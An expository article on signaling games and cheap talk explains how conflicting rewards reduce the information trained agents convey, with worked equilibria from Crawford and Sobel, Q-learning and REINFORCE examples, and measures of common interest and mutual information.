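# How conflicting rewards affect what trained agents tell each other in signaling games

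## Signaling games, cheap talk and agents trained by reward

A signaling game is a model of communication between two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows a fact about the world, called the state, and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and chooses an action. Each player receives a payoff that depends on the state and the action. The philosopher David Lewis described the best-known version in 1969 to explain how signals with no built-in meaning could acquire one. Economists used the same structure to study when to believe someone who has a stake in the outcome. More recently, computer scientists have put learning programs in both roles and trained them by reward. They usually give both programs the same reward, but in a smaller group of experiments they give them different rewards and vary how much those rewards differ.

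### Two boxes and two lights

Suppose a prize is in the left box or the right box, with equal probability. The sender sees which box holds it and flashes a red or blue light. The receiver sees only the light and opens one box. Both players earn 1 if the prize is inside and 0 if it isn't. Without the light, the receiver can only guess, and each player averages 0.5. If the sender flashes red for left and blue for right, and the receiver opens the matching box, each player earns 1 every time, a gain of 0.5. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the same game in abstract form and calculates the same gain from communication.

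The choice of red for left is arbitrary, since blue for left and red for right would work just as well if the receiver read the lights that way. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, calls either perfect code a signaling system and describes a simple way for two players to reach one. The sender has an urn for each box, holding one red ball and one blue. The receiver has an urn for each light, holding one ball marked "left" and one marked "right". In each round, a player draws a ball from the urn matching what it has seen, does what the ball indicates and puts it back. If the prize is on the left, the sender draws red and the receiver draws "left" from its red urn, both earn 1 and each adds another ball of the kind it drew. The probability that the sender flashes red when the prize is on the left then rises from one half to two thirds, as does the probability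 that the receiver opens the left box when it sees red. Once the code is perfect, each flash carries one bit, exactly enough to identify which of two equally likely boxes holds the prize.

A variant of this game changes one payoff, so that the sender earns 2 instead of 0 when the prize is on the right and the receiver opens the left box.

| Prize | Box opened | Sender, shared rewards | Sender, after the change | Receiver, both games |
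|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The sender now does better when the receiver opens the left box, wherever the prize is. If red still meant left, a sender that saw the prize on the right would earn 1 from flashing blue and 2 from flashing red. It would therefore flash red wherever the prize was, and red would carry no information. Any other code fails for the same reason. If a light made "left" the better bet, the receiver would open the left box, and the sender would flash that light every time. The only stable arrangements leave the receiver at even odds whichever light it sees, so the message's value to the receiver falls from 0.5 to zero.

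Conflicting rewards can hurt the sender as well as the receiver. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows this with a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability. Rayco earns 1 from giving a high-ability Sally the demanding job, 3 from giving a low-ability Sally the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. At first Sally also earns only from a good match, 2 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. She has no reason to lie, and honest talk gives her 1.5 on average and Rayco 2. Farrell and Rabin then let a low-ability Sally earn 2 from the demanding job, which gives her a reason to claim high ability. Rayco can no longer believe that claim even when it is true, so it always offers the undemanding job, and the averages fall to 0.5 for Sally and 1.5 for Rayco.

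### Cheap talk, equilibrium and babbling

The lights and Sally's claims are both cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define as costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages. Farrell had already used the same three properties in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (1987).

Cheap talk is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Costless means that payoffs depend on the state and the action, not on the message. An expensive degree that only able applicants would find worth taking is also a signal, but it isn't cheap talk. Nonbinding means that the sender may send any message after seeing the state, and the receiver may take any action after reading it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, contrasts this with models of commitment, in which the sender fixes its message policy in advance and more outcomes become possible. Nonverifiable means that every message is available in every state, so no message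 is proof of anything. Messages can still affect payoffs indirectly, through the receiver's reaction.

Theorists study what such talk can achieve by looking for equilibria. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, define a Nash equilibrium of this kind of game as a message rule for the sender and an action rule for the receiver from which neither can profitably deviate. Each rule is then a best response to the other, meaning that it earns its player the most given what the other player does. A common refinement, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, also requires the receiver's beliefs after any message in use to follow by Bayes' rule from the sender's actual message rule. Under shared rewards, the code "red for left, blue for right" is an equilibrium in both senses.

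Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when the players' interests coincide completely. In this equilibrium, the sender's messages are unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the messages contain no information for the receiver to use and no message would change the receiver's action.

Farrell and Rabin consider babbling an absurd prediction for the first version of Sally's story, because she and Rayco both speak English, "my ability is high" has a plain meaning, and Rayco has no reason to doubt it. That argument doesn't apply to agents trained from scratch. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that these agents' symbols have no meaning or rules of use at the start of training. The agents therefore begin close to babbling and have to learn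 to communicate informatively.

### How the agents learn

Trained agents do not solve for equilibria. They try messages and actions, collect rewards, and shift toward whatever has paid.

The simplest method is tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimated payoffs. The sender's table has a row for each state and a column for each message, and the receiver's has a row for each message and a column for each action. After each round an agent corrects the one entry it used:

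new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast new experience replaces old. The agent chooses by a softmax rule, picking each option with probability proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a high temperature the agent explores, trying all options about equally often, and at a low one it nearly always takes the option with the best estimate. Condorelli and Furlan train both players this way and let the temperature decay toward zero. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, train only the sender, mix in a small share of purely random messages, and assume that the receiver knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally to it.

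One round of the two-box game with the changed payoff illustrates the rule. Let α and τ both be 0.5, and suppose the pair has already learned the honest code. In the sender's row for "prize on the right", the estimate is 1 for blue and 0 for red. The softmax weights are exp(2), about 7.4, and exp(0), which is 1, so the sender still tries red about 12% of the time. Suppose it flashes red in this round and the receiver opens the left box. The sender earns 2, and its estimate for red rises to 0 + 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1. The two estimates are now equal, so the sender will flash red with probability 0.5 the next time the prize is on the right. With shared rewards, the same choice would have earned 0, and the probability of red would have stayed at about 12%.

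The receiver also learns from this round. It earned 0 for opening the left box after red, so its estimate for that action drops from 1 to 0.5, and its probability of opening the left box after red falls from 88% to 73%.

Agents built from neural networks often learn by policy gradient instead. The network turns what the agent sees into a probability for each option, and training adjusts those probabilities directly, without a table of payoffs. The standard rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes a choice more likely after a good reward and less likely after a poor one, usually judged against a baseline such as the recent average. Suppose a sender starts with a preference score of 0 for each of two lights, red and blue, so it flashes each half the time. It flashes red and earns 1 against a baseline of 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, red's score changes by 0.4 × (1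 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1 and blue's by −0.1, which raises the probability of red from 50% to about 55%. Because a network uses the same weights for many states, an update made in one state also changes the messages sent in similar ones.

If the message is a string of continuous numbers, a designer can pass error signals back from the receiver to the sender, and Lazaridou and Baroni observe that the two agents then amount to a single large network. Error signals cannot pass back this way through a discrete symbol, so each agent learns only from its own reward and treats the other as part of its environment.

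### Why training may not end where theory predicts

That environment changes as the other agent learns. In the round above, the sender raised its estimate for red because the receiver opened the left box, but the same round made the receiver less likely to open it again. If an agent's rewards depended only on its own choices, known results would guarantee that its policy became optimal. Condorelli and Furlan note that this guarantee no longer holds when both agents learn at once. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved a general theorem in 2003, restated by Garrido-Merchán, that no smooth, memoryless learning rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts without reference to the other's payoffs. Rules with some memory and randomness can do better, and the simpler rules still work in many games, so the theorem doesn't imply that learning will fail in a particular game.

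Exploration also makes messages less reliable. Suppose a state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a receiver tries to match it. The sender reports honestly, except that one message in ten is random because the sender is exploring. A receiver that hears "1" should choose 0.95, because the report is accurate nine times in ten and the state otherwise averages 0.5 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95). Calvano and colleagues identify this caution as an obstacle to communication even between players who want the same thing, because the sender finds that the receiver under-reacts and starts to benefit from exaggerating.

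Even when the agents' interests agree, the two-box game has two perfect codes and babbling as equilibria, and equilibrium theory alone does not predict which one a training run will reach. The order in which the agents learn can determine the outcome. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives an example in which the signal is itself an action with a payoff, so it is not strictly cheap talk. The sender learns which of two facts holds and picks an action worth 4, 3 or 0. The receiver sees the action and earns a bonus for naming the fact. If the sender first settles on the action worth 4 in both cases, the receiver has no reason to attend to it and the sender then has no reason to vary it, so they get stuck even though their interests do not conflict. The pair earns an average of 4 plus half the bonus. Using the second-best action for one of the facts would earn them 3.5 plus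 the whole bonus, which is more whenever the bonus exceeds 1.

Persistent noise can also affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Garrido-Merchán calculates the long-run behavior of one noisy learning rule in a coordination game with a risky equilibrium worth 4 to each player and a safe one worth 3. As the noise approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time at the safe equilibrium. If messages carry no information at the end of training, therefore, conflicting rewards may have removed the incentive to be honest, or the agents may have settled into babbling for unrelated reasons. Training the same agents on shared rewards helps distinguish these explanations.

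### What could happen as rewards diverge

In theory, a fully revealing equilibrium exists when the players' interests are identical. When their interests are exactly opposed, no equilibrium gives either player a higher payoff than babbling does. The answer is less clear when interests only partly conflict, and communication could then take several forms.

As the agents' rewards diverge, their messages could stop being informative at a threshold or lose information gradually. In the two-box game, the honest code holds as the sender's prize for a wrong action rises from 0 to 1, but fails at any amount above 1. Gradual loss requires finer states and actions than two boxes allow. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that, in such games, vaguer messages can still carry information under moderate conflict.

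Messages could also mislead the receiver. In equilibrium, a receiver does at least as well on average as it would with no message, because it can always ignore what it hears. A receiver that is still learning can do worse, as in the worked round, where it opened the wrong box because red used to mean left. Experiments are needed to show whether training passes quickly through such rounds or keeps returning to them.

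## What cheap-talk theory predicts as interests diverge

In the two-box game, the honest code either holds or collapses completely. Economists study the cases in between with a game in which the state can be any point on a line and the players disagree by a fixed amount. Crawford and Sobel introduced this game in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Two groups, Condorelli and Furlan, and Calvano and colleagues, train agents on versions of it.

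In its most widely used form, the state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number a. The payoffs are:

receiver: −(a − θ)²

sender: −(a − θ − b)²

The receiver wants a to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + b. Both players know the size of the bias, b. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares the sender to an adviser who always favors somewhat stronger action than the decision maker does. The adviser and decision maker agree that a worse crisis calls for a bigger response, but they disagree about how big.

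Because losses are squared, the receiver's best action is the average of the states in which the sender would have sent the message it received. Its expected loss is then the variance of those states. With no message, it chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12 (about 0.083) on average. A convenient measure of informativeness is the share of this loss that the messages remove.

### Why exact reports fail and vague ones can survive

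If the receiver believed exact reports, a sender with a bias of 0.05 that saw the state 0.40 would report 0.45 and get its favorite action. Senders in other states would inflate their reports too, so the receiver would be wrong to believe them.

With vague messages, the sender can't exaggerate by just a little. If it can say only "low" or "high", a sender whose state is just below the boundary must choose between an action lower than it wants and one higher than it wants. If the high action is far enough above what the sender wants, it prefers to be honest.

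Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of the game, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. This is called a partition equilibrium. Wolitzky gives a short proof that compares any two actions the receiver chooses in equilibrium. If the sender prefers the higher action in some state, it also prefers it in every higher state, so the states leading to each action form an unbroken interval.

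The number of intervals is also finite. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender's ideal action is b above the state and halfway between the receiver's two actions. The lower action is an average of states below the boundary, so it is at least b below the sender's ideal. The higher action is therefore at least b above the ideal, which puts the two actions at least 2b apart. Only finitely many actions with that spacing fit between 0 and 1.

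*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist and supplies a correct proof. The theorem still holds, and the equilibria can be worked out directly when the state is uniformly distributed and losses are squared.

### How many intervals a given bias allows

Call three successive boundaries t₀, t₁ and t₂. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, so its two actions are (t₀ + t₁)/2 and (t₁ + t₂)/2. A sender at t₁ must be indifferent between them, or senders just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. Its ideal action, t₁ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

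t₁ + b = (t₀ + 2t₁ + t₂)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives:

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If two adjacent intervals were equally long, the receiver's two actions would be equally far from the boundary state, and a sender at that state would pick the upper message because it prefers a higher action. For the sender to be indifferent there, the halfway point between the actions must rise by b. With the lower interval fixed, this means the upper action must rise by 2b. That action is the midpoint of the upper interval, so the top of the interval must rise by 4b.

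This rule limits the number of intervals. If the lowest has length w and there are N of them, the lengths are w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and they must add up to 1:

Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The length w has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. Two intervals require a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12, four below 1/24 and ten below 1/180. Garrido-Merchán points out that the formula doesn't include vocabulary size, so giving the agents more symbols doesn't let them say more in equilibrium.

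A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1, but not four, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above 1. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and each of the others is 0.2 longer than the one below. The lengths are therefore 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. The receiver chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. At the upper cut, the sender's ideal action is 0.517, which is 0.217 away from both 0.3 and 0.733, so the sender is indifferent between them, as required.

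An interval of length L contains the state with probability L and leaves a variance of L²/12, so it contributes L³/12 to the receiver's expected loss. The three contributions add up to 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 without a message, so the messages remove about 81% of the variance.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Receiver's actions | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 81% |
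| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15, 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05, 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0% |

An equilibrium with N intervals removes a share 1 − 1/N² − 4b²(N² − 1) of the variance, for any N that the bias b allows. As the bias grows, the number of intervals falls in whole steps, but the share of variance removed changes continuously. As b approaches 1/12, the lowest of three intervals shrinks to nothing, and the other two reach the lengths they have in the two-interval equilibrium. The same happens at 1/4, where the lower of two intervals shrinks to nothing and messages stop carrying information.

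The lost information also hurts the sender. Wolitzky shows that the sender's expected loss is the receiver's plus b². At a bias of 0.05, the sender loses 0.0184 in the three-interval equilibrium but would lose only 0.0025 if the receiver always knew the state. The sender can't offset this loss by exaggerating, because a receiver that understands the code chooses actions that average 0.5, whatever the code is. The sender would therefore gain if it could commit to exact reports.

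### The same game with six states

Tabular learners need a finite list of states, so Condorelli and Furlan use six: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Their receiver picks an action from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which include the average of every run of neighboring states. The payoffs are unchanged. The gaps between states change the thresholds considerably, because the smallest possible exaggeration is now 0.2.

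Under full revelation, an honest sender gets the action θ, which is b below its ideal. If it claims the next state up, it gets θ + 0.2, which is 0.2 − b above its ideal. Honesty is at least as good when b ≤ 0.2 − b, or b ≤ 0.1. More generally, full revelation is an equilibrium when b is at most half the spacing between states. With 101 states the limit would be 0.005, which illustrates Wolitzky's point that a fine enough grid rules out full revelation at any fixed bias.

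The informative code that remains an equilibrium at the largest bias reveals only whether the state is 0. The receiver answers one message with 0 and the other with 0.6, the average of the remaining five states. In state 0, honesty leads to an action b away from the sender's ideal, and lying leads to one 0.6 − b away. The sender is therefore honest when b ≤ 0.6 − b, or b ≤ 0.3. Above that, babbling is the only equilibrium, as Condorelli and Furlan also report.

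The same check covers the intermediate cases. If a group of n states lies just below a group of m states, a sender in the highest state of the lower group has no reason to claim to be in the upper group as long as b ≤ 0.05 × (m − n + 2). With six states, m − n can be at most 4, so the largest b that meets this condition is again 0.3. Frug (2016), in *A note on optimal cheap talk equilibria in a discrete state space*, shows that discrete games also have equilibria that don't divide the states into neat groups. But he proves that the receiver's best equilibrium always divides them this way when utilities are concave and the sender is biased upward, as here. Comparing groupings is therefore enough to find the most that messages can reveal.

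| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Every state separate | 100% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.15 | 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 86% |
| Above 0.15, up to 0.2 | 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 69% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.3 | 0; 0.2 to 1 | 43% |
| Above 0.3 | All states together (babbling) | 0% |

In the six-state game, informativeness falls in discrete steps. Each grouping removes a fixed share of the variance as long as it remains an equilibrium, and at a bias of 0.3 the share drops from 43% to zero. At a bias of 0.2, the best code removes 69% of the variance, compared with 27% in the continuous game. An experimenter who applied the continuous formula to six-state agents would therefore wrongly conclude that they were communicating more than theory allows.

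### A ceiling on information, not a forecast

These figures describe the most informative equilibrium at each bias. Babbling is always an equilibrium too, and there is an equilibrium with each number of intervals from one to the maximum. At a bias of 0.05 in the continuous game, the three equilibria remove 0%, 72% and 81% of the variance. The theory implies that players in equilibrium will remove at most 81%, but not that they will remove that much.

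*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this problem from the harmless interchangeability of symbols, such as red and blue in the two-box game. Swapping symbols changes neither which states lead to which actions nor how much the receiver learns, whereas moving from three intervals to one changes both.

The ceiling also applies only to agents that have reached an equilibrium, so Garrido-Merchán's description of it as a hard limit for any architecture is too strong for agents that are still adjusting to each other. Calvano and colleagues find that partition equilibria are unstable for their learning sender.

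### Arguments for the most informative equilibrium

Economists who apply the model usually assume that players reach the equilibrium with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel's reason was that both players prefer this equilibrium before the sender learns the state. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, don't find this convincing, because the sender may prefer a different equilibrium once it has seen the state. For example, with a bias of 0.05 and a state of 0.45, babbling gives the sender exactly the action it wants, 0.5, while the three-interval equilibrium gives it 0.3.

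Standard refinements of equilibrium don't help either. They restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that nobody was supposed to send, but when messages are free, players can use all of them in any equilibrium. Joseph Farrell proposed a stricter test, which rejects an equilibrium if some group of senders could benefit from a new message that truthfully identified them. In the uniform game, that test is too strict. At a bias of 0.05, senders with states above about 0.756 would gain if they announced that fact and were believed, so even the three-interval equilibrium fails. Chen and colleagues note that when the game has more than one equilibrium, none passes.

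Chen and colleagues propose a test that considers only the sender with the lowest state. An equilibrium passes if that sender does at least as well in it as it would if the receiver knew its state. They call this condition "no incentive to separate". A sender biased upward has no obvious reason to pretend that the state is low, so the receiver should believe a claim that it is 0. The receiver would then choose 0, which is b away from the sender's ideal, so an equilibrium passes if its lowest action is no higher than 2b. At a bias of 0.05, that limit is 0.1. Babbling fails with a lowest action of 0.5, two intervals fail with 0.2, and three pass with 0.067. Chen and colleagues prove that only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes under a regularity condition that the uniform game satisfies.

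They justify the test with three small departures from pure cheap talk. The first lets the sender prove that the state is no higher than it really is, so the sender in the lowest state can identify itself and break any equilibrium that fails the test. If the sender could instead prove that the state was no lower than it really is, every sender would end up revealing the state. The second adds a small chance that the sender is honest and a small chance that the receiver believes whatever it hears. The third gives the sender a small cost of lying. As the chances or the cost shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain pass the test.

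The arguments that rely on honest players or penalties for lying assume that messages have literal meanings and that a sender who observes a higher state never makes a lower claim than one who observes a lower state. Neither assumption holds for agents that start with meaningless symbols.

The test is also weaker when there are only a few states. Chen and colleagues give a three-state example in which both full revelation and a less informative code pass. In the six-state game, babbling passes once the bias b reaches 0.25, because the receiver's action of 0.5 is then at most 2b. An informative equilibrium still exists up to a bias of 0.3.

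Gordon and colleagues offer an argument based on learning, which is closer to the situation of trained agents. They assume that the messages have a known order, that higher states never lead to lower messages, and that higher messages never lead to lower actions. Each player then repeatedly switches to its best response to the other. Suppose the bias is 0.05, there are three messages, and the players start out babbling, with the sender always using the middle one. Under the ordering assumption, the receiver treats the unused low message as a sign of state 0 and the unused high message as a sign of state 1, so it answers the three messages with 0, 0.5 and 1. The sender's best response is to send the low message in states below 0.2 and the high message in states above 0.7. The receiver then changes its actions to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.85, and the sender moves its cutoffs to 0.225 and 0.6. If they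 continue, the cutoffs converge to 0.133 and 0.467, the same as in the most informative equilibrium.

Gordon and colleagues prove that such sequences reach this equilibrium from any starting point if there are enough messages and only one outcome passes the test of Chen and colleagues. They reach the same equilibrium by repeatedly deleting strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If there are more messages than intervals, the sender ends up using only the highest ones, and the receiver correctly discounts this inflated language.

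This argument depends heavily on the ordering assumption. A Q-learning sender explores by trying every message in every state, so a rarely used message is not evidence of an extreme state, and the receiver has no reason to connect the lowest symbol with the lowest state. Q-learners also adjust their estimates gradually instead of jumping to a best response. Babbling could therefore last much longer among Q-learners than it does in this argument.

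*Evolutionary Stability in Games of Communication* (Blume, Kim and Sobel, 1993) instead uses evolutionary arguments to determine which outcomes could persist in a population that newcomers with different strategies might enter. When interests coincide, the stable outcomes are efficient. When interests partly coincide, the outcome without communication never belongs to a set that resists entry. If sending any message slightly lowers the sender's payoff, the sender's preferred outcome is stable.

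Economists disagree about how well evolutionary arguments can identify which equilibrium will arise. Condorelli and Furlan cite the work as showing that when an evolutionarily stable equilibrium exists, it is the most informative one. Chen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that work, consider the power of such arguments limited because senders with different states prefer different equilibria. Ruling out silence is also a weaker result than selecting the most informative equilibrium, so the case for expecting some communication at a moderate bias is stronger than the case for expecting the maximum. Condorelli and Furlan present their own simulations as a caution against assuming the maximum.

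### Predictions that experiments can test

An experimenter can raise the bias in small increments, train agents at each level until they settle, and measure how much their messages reveal. The most that messages can reveal in equilibrium should fall as the bias rises. Agents that settle above this limit would contradict the theory, but settling below it would contradict only the arguments for expecting the most informative equilibrium.

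With six states, the ceiling should drop just above biases of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3 and stay flat in between. Averaging over many training runs could hide these steps, because runs at two different levels average to a value between them, so the experimenter also has to examine individual runs. Above 0.3, the messages of settled agents should carry no information, and neither longer training nor a larger vocabulary should change that.

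The theory also predicts where messages will be vague. A sender that wants higher actions should distinguish low states more finely than high ones, as in the code that separates 0, pairs 0.2 with 0.4 and groups 0.6, 0.8 and 1 together. If the experimenter reverses the sign of the bias, the vague messages should move to the low states. Vagueness that came only from a failure to learn a good code should not reverse in this way.

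## Measuring conflict of interest and measuring information

To test these predictions, researchers must measure how far the agents' interests diverge and how much information their messages convey. They measure each in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

### Three scales of conflict

The bias b suits games in which states and actions are numbers. Condorelli and Furlan raise it from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.005 and can compare each result with an exact prediction. But no value of b makes the sender's and receiver's interests completely opposed. In Condorelli and Furlan's game, both want the highest action when the state is 1, however large b is.

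The reward weight β works in any game, because the experimenter leaves the game unchanged and trains each agent on its own reward plus β times its partner's. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, train pairs of selfish agents at β = 0 and pairs of prosocial agents at β = 1, the two ends of this scale. Two prosocial agents have identical goals in any game, but the conflict between two selfish agents depends on the game, and there may be none, as in the original two-box game. The scale also depends on units, because doubling all of the partner's rewards makes the same β count for twice as much. In Crawford and Sobel's game, a positive β for the sender has the same effect as a smaller bias.

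Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, constructed an index that uses only the order in which each agent ranks the actions. For each state, they take every pair of actions and count the pairs that the sender and receiver rank in opposite order, a count known as the Kendall tau distance. They average it over the states and rescale it:

C = 1 − (average number of pairs ranked in opposite order) / (number of pairs)

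C is 1 if the agents rank the actions identically in every state and 0 if their rankings are always reversed. The two-box game has only one pair of actions, left and right. With shared rewards, the agents rank the pair the same way in both states, so C = 1. After the change in payoffs, they agree only when the prize is on the left, so C = 0.5. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) gives an example with three actions, which form three pairs. The agents disagree about two pairs in one state, none in another and two in the third. They disagree about an average of 4/3 pairs per state, so C = 1 − (4/3)/3, or about 0.56.

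### Informative messages at zero common interest

Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated random games with three equally likely states, three messages and three actions, drawing each payoff from the whole numbers 0 to 99. For each of the ten possible values of C, they searched 1,500 games by computer for a Nash equilibrium in which the receiver's actions vary with the state. The proportion of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. Only a small minority had one at low values, including a few at C = 0. The search can miss equilibria, so the true proportions may be higher.

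Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple game of this kind. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Y | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Z | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In every state, the sender's favorite action is the receiver's least favorite, and vice versa. The game nevertheless has an equilibrium in which the sender flashes red in state 1, blue in state 3, and either color with equal probability in state 2. The receiver answers red with X, and answers blue with Y two thirds of the time and Z one third. After red, it would prefer Z if it knew the state was 1, but the state could also be 2, where Z would earn it nothing. After blue, all three actions earn it 2 on average, so it is willing to mix Y and Z. The receiver's actions then carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of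 a possible 1.58.

Neither agent gains from this information. If the receiver ignored the messages and always chose X, the sender would average 3 and the receiver 3.33, the same as in the informative equilibrium. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez call the equilibrium very fragile, because the receiver can stop responding to messages without earning less. They found other examples at C = 0 that are less fragile.

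Agents that rank the actions in opposite orders can still partly agree. In state 1, both agents value X almost as highly as their own favorite action. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore tried a stricter index, which also counts whether the agents agree that an action is better or worse than average for that state. They still found informative equilibria when this index was zero. They don't claim that any exist in constant-sum games, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss.

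Martínez and Godfrey-Smith later simulated populations of senders and receivers in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than average. At each value of C, they ran 1,500 games from 1,000 random starting points each. The proportion of runs that ended with communication had a correlation of 0.999 with the proportion of games that had an informative equilibrium. At C = 0, communication was rare and no run settled at an informative equilibrium.

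Complete common interest didn't guarantee communication either. In 165 of the 1,500 games with C = 1, no run produced communication, because the same action was best in every state, so the receiver had no use for a message.

### Equal scores, unequal conflict

In the changed two-box game, the sender earns 2 when the prize is on the right and the receiver opens the left box. Any amount above 1 would give the same C, 0.5, because only the ranking of payoffs counts. Suppose an experimenter adds 60% of the receiver's reward to the sender's. Honesty then earns the sender 1.6 when the prize is on the right. This makes honesty worthwhile in a game where misleading the receiver earns 1.5, but not in one where it earns 5, even though both games have the same C.

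The size of the receiver's payoffs also matters, especially for vague messages. In an example from *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, a message leaves the receiver with two equally likely states. One action earns the receiver 8 in both states, and two others each earn it 10 in one state and 0 in the other, for an average of 5. The receiver chooses the safe action, as the sender wants. If the safe action gave it 4 instead of 8, its ranking of the actions in each state would stay the same, and so would C, but the receiver would no longer choose the safe action.

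The index can also be high when communication is impossible. In Condorelli and Furlan's six-state game, babbling is the only equilibrium when the bias is just above 0.3, but the agents still rank about three quarters of all action pairs alike, so C is about 0.75. C is this high partly because a disagreement about two poor actions counts as much as one about the best action. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith tried giving the best actions extra weight, but the resulting index predicted communication less well. C is therefore a poor guide to any particular game, although it predicts the average over many random games well.

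### Mutual information and the receiver's error

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The starting uncertainty is the entropy H, measured in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely boxes and log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, for six equally likely states. Condorelli and Furlan divide the mutual information between state and message by the entropy of the state:

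share of entropy removed = [H(state) − H(state given message)] / H(state)

The result is 1 if the message always identifies the state and 0 if the message and state are unrelated. Condorelli and Furlan note that with equally likely states, this measure gives equal weight to information about every part of the range. It does not reflect whether confusing two states is a small or large mistake.

The reduction in the receiver's error does account for that. With squared losses, this reduction is the share of variance removed, the measure used for the equilibria above. The table compares the two measures for several codes in the six-state game, assuming the receiver responds optimally.

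| States that share a message | Bits | Entropy removed | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state separate | 2.58 | 100% | 100% |
| 0; 0.2 and 0.4; 0.6 to 1 | 1.46 | 56% | 86% |
| 0 and 0.2; 0.4 to 1 | 0.92 | 36% | 69% |
| 0; 0.2 to 1 | 0.65 | 25% | 43% |
| 0 and 1; 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.92 | 36% | 0% |
| All states together | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Two of these codes remove the same share of the entropy, about 36%, because both divide the states into a group of two and a group of four. In the first, one message covers 0 and 0.2, so the receiver can answer it with 0.1 and the other message with 0.7, which removes 69% of the variance. In the second, one message covers 0 and 1 and the other covers the four states in between. The average state is then 0.5 after either message, so the receiver's best action never changes and its error doesn't fall.

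This code for the extremes is an equilibrium at any bias, because a sender whose messages have no effect has no reason to change them. Above a bias of 0.3, the theory rules out only messages that change the receiver's actions, so positive mutual information would not contradict it, even from agents that had settled.

The receiver's task determines whether such a message is useless. If the receiver earned 1 for naming the exact state and nothing otherwise, the same code would raise its chance of success from 1/6 to 1/3.

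Godfrey-Smith and Martínez avoid counting unused messages by measuring the mutual information between states and actions. In their games, the receiver can learn about the state only from the message, so its actions can vary with the state only if the messages are informative and the receiver uses them. This measure is zero for the code that groups the extremes. A positive value, such as the 0.67 bits in the game with C = 0, doesn't show that anyone benefits.

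### Payoffs and the no-communication baseline

Comparing payoffs with the no-communication baseline measures the benefit of communication. In the six-state game, a receiver with no message chooses 0.5 and loses 7/60, or about 0.117, on average. If the receiver responds optimally to messages, its gain over this baseline equals the reduction in its error. If it responds badly, its payoff is lower than the information in the messages would allow. Calvano and colleagues also judge communication by how far payoffs rise above the babbling level. Comparing each agent's payoff with the baseline separately can show whether one gains by making the other worse off.

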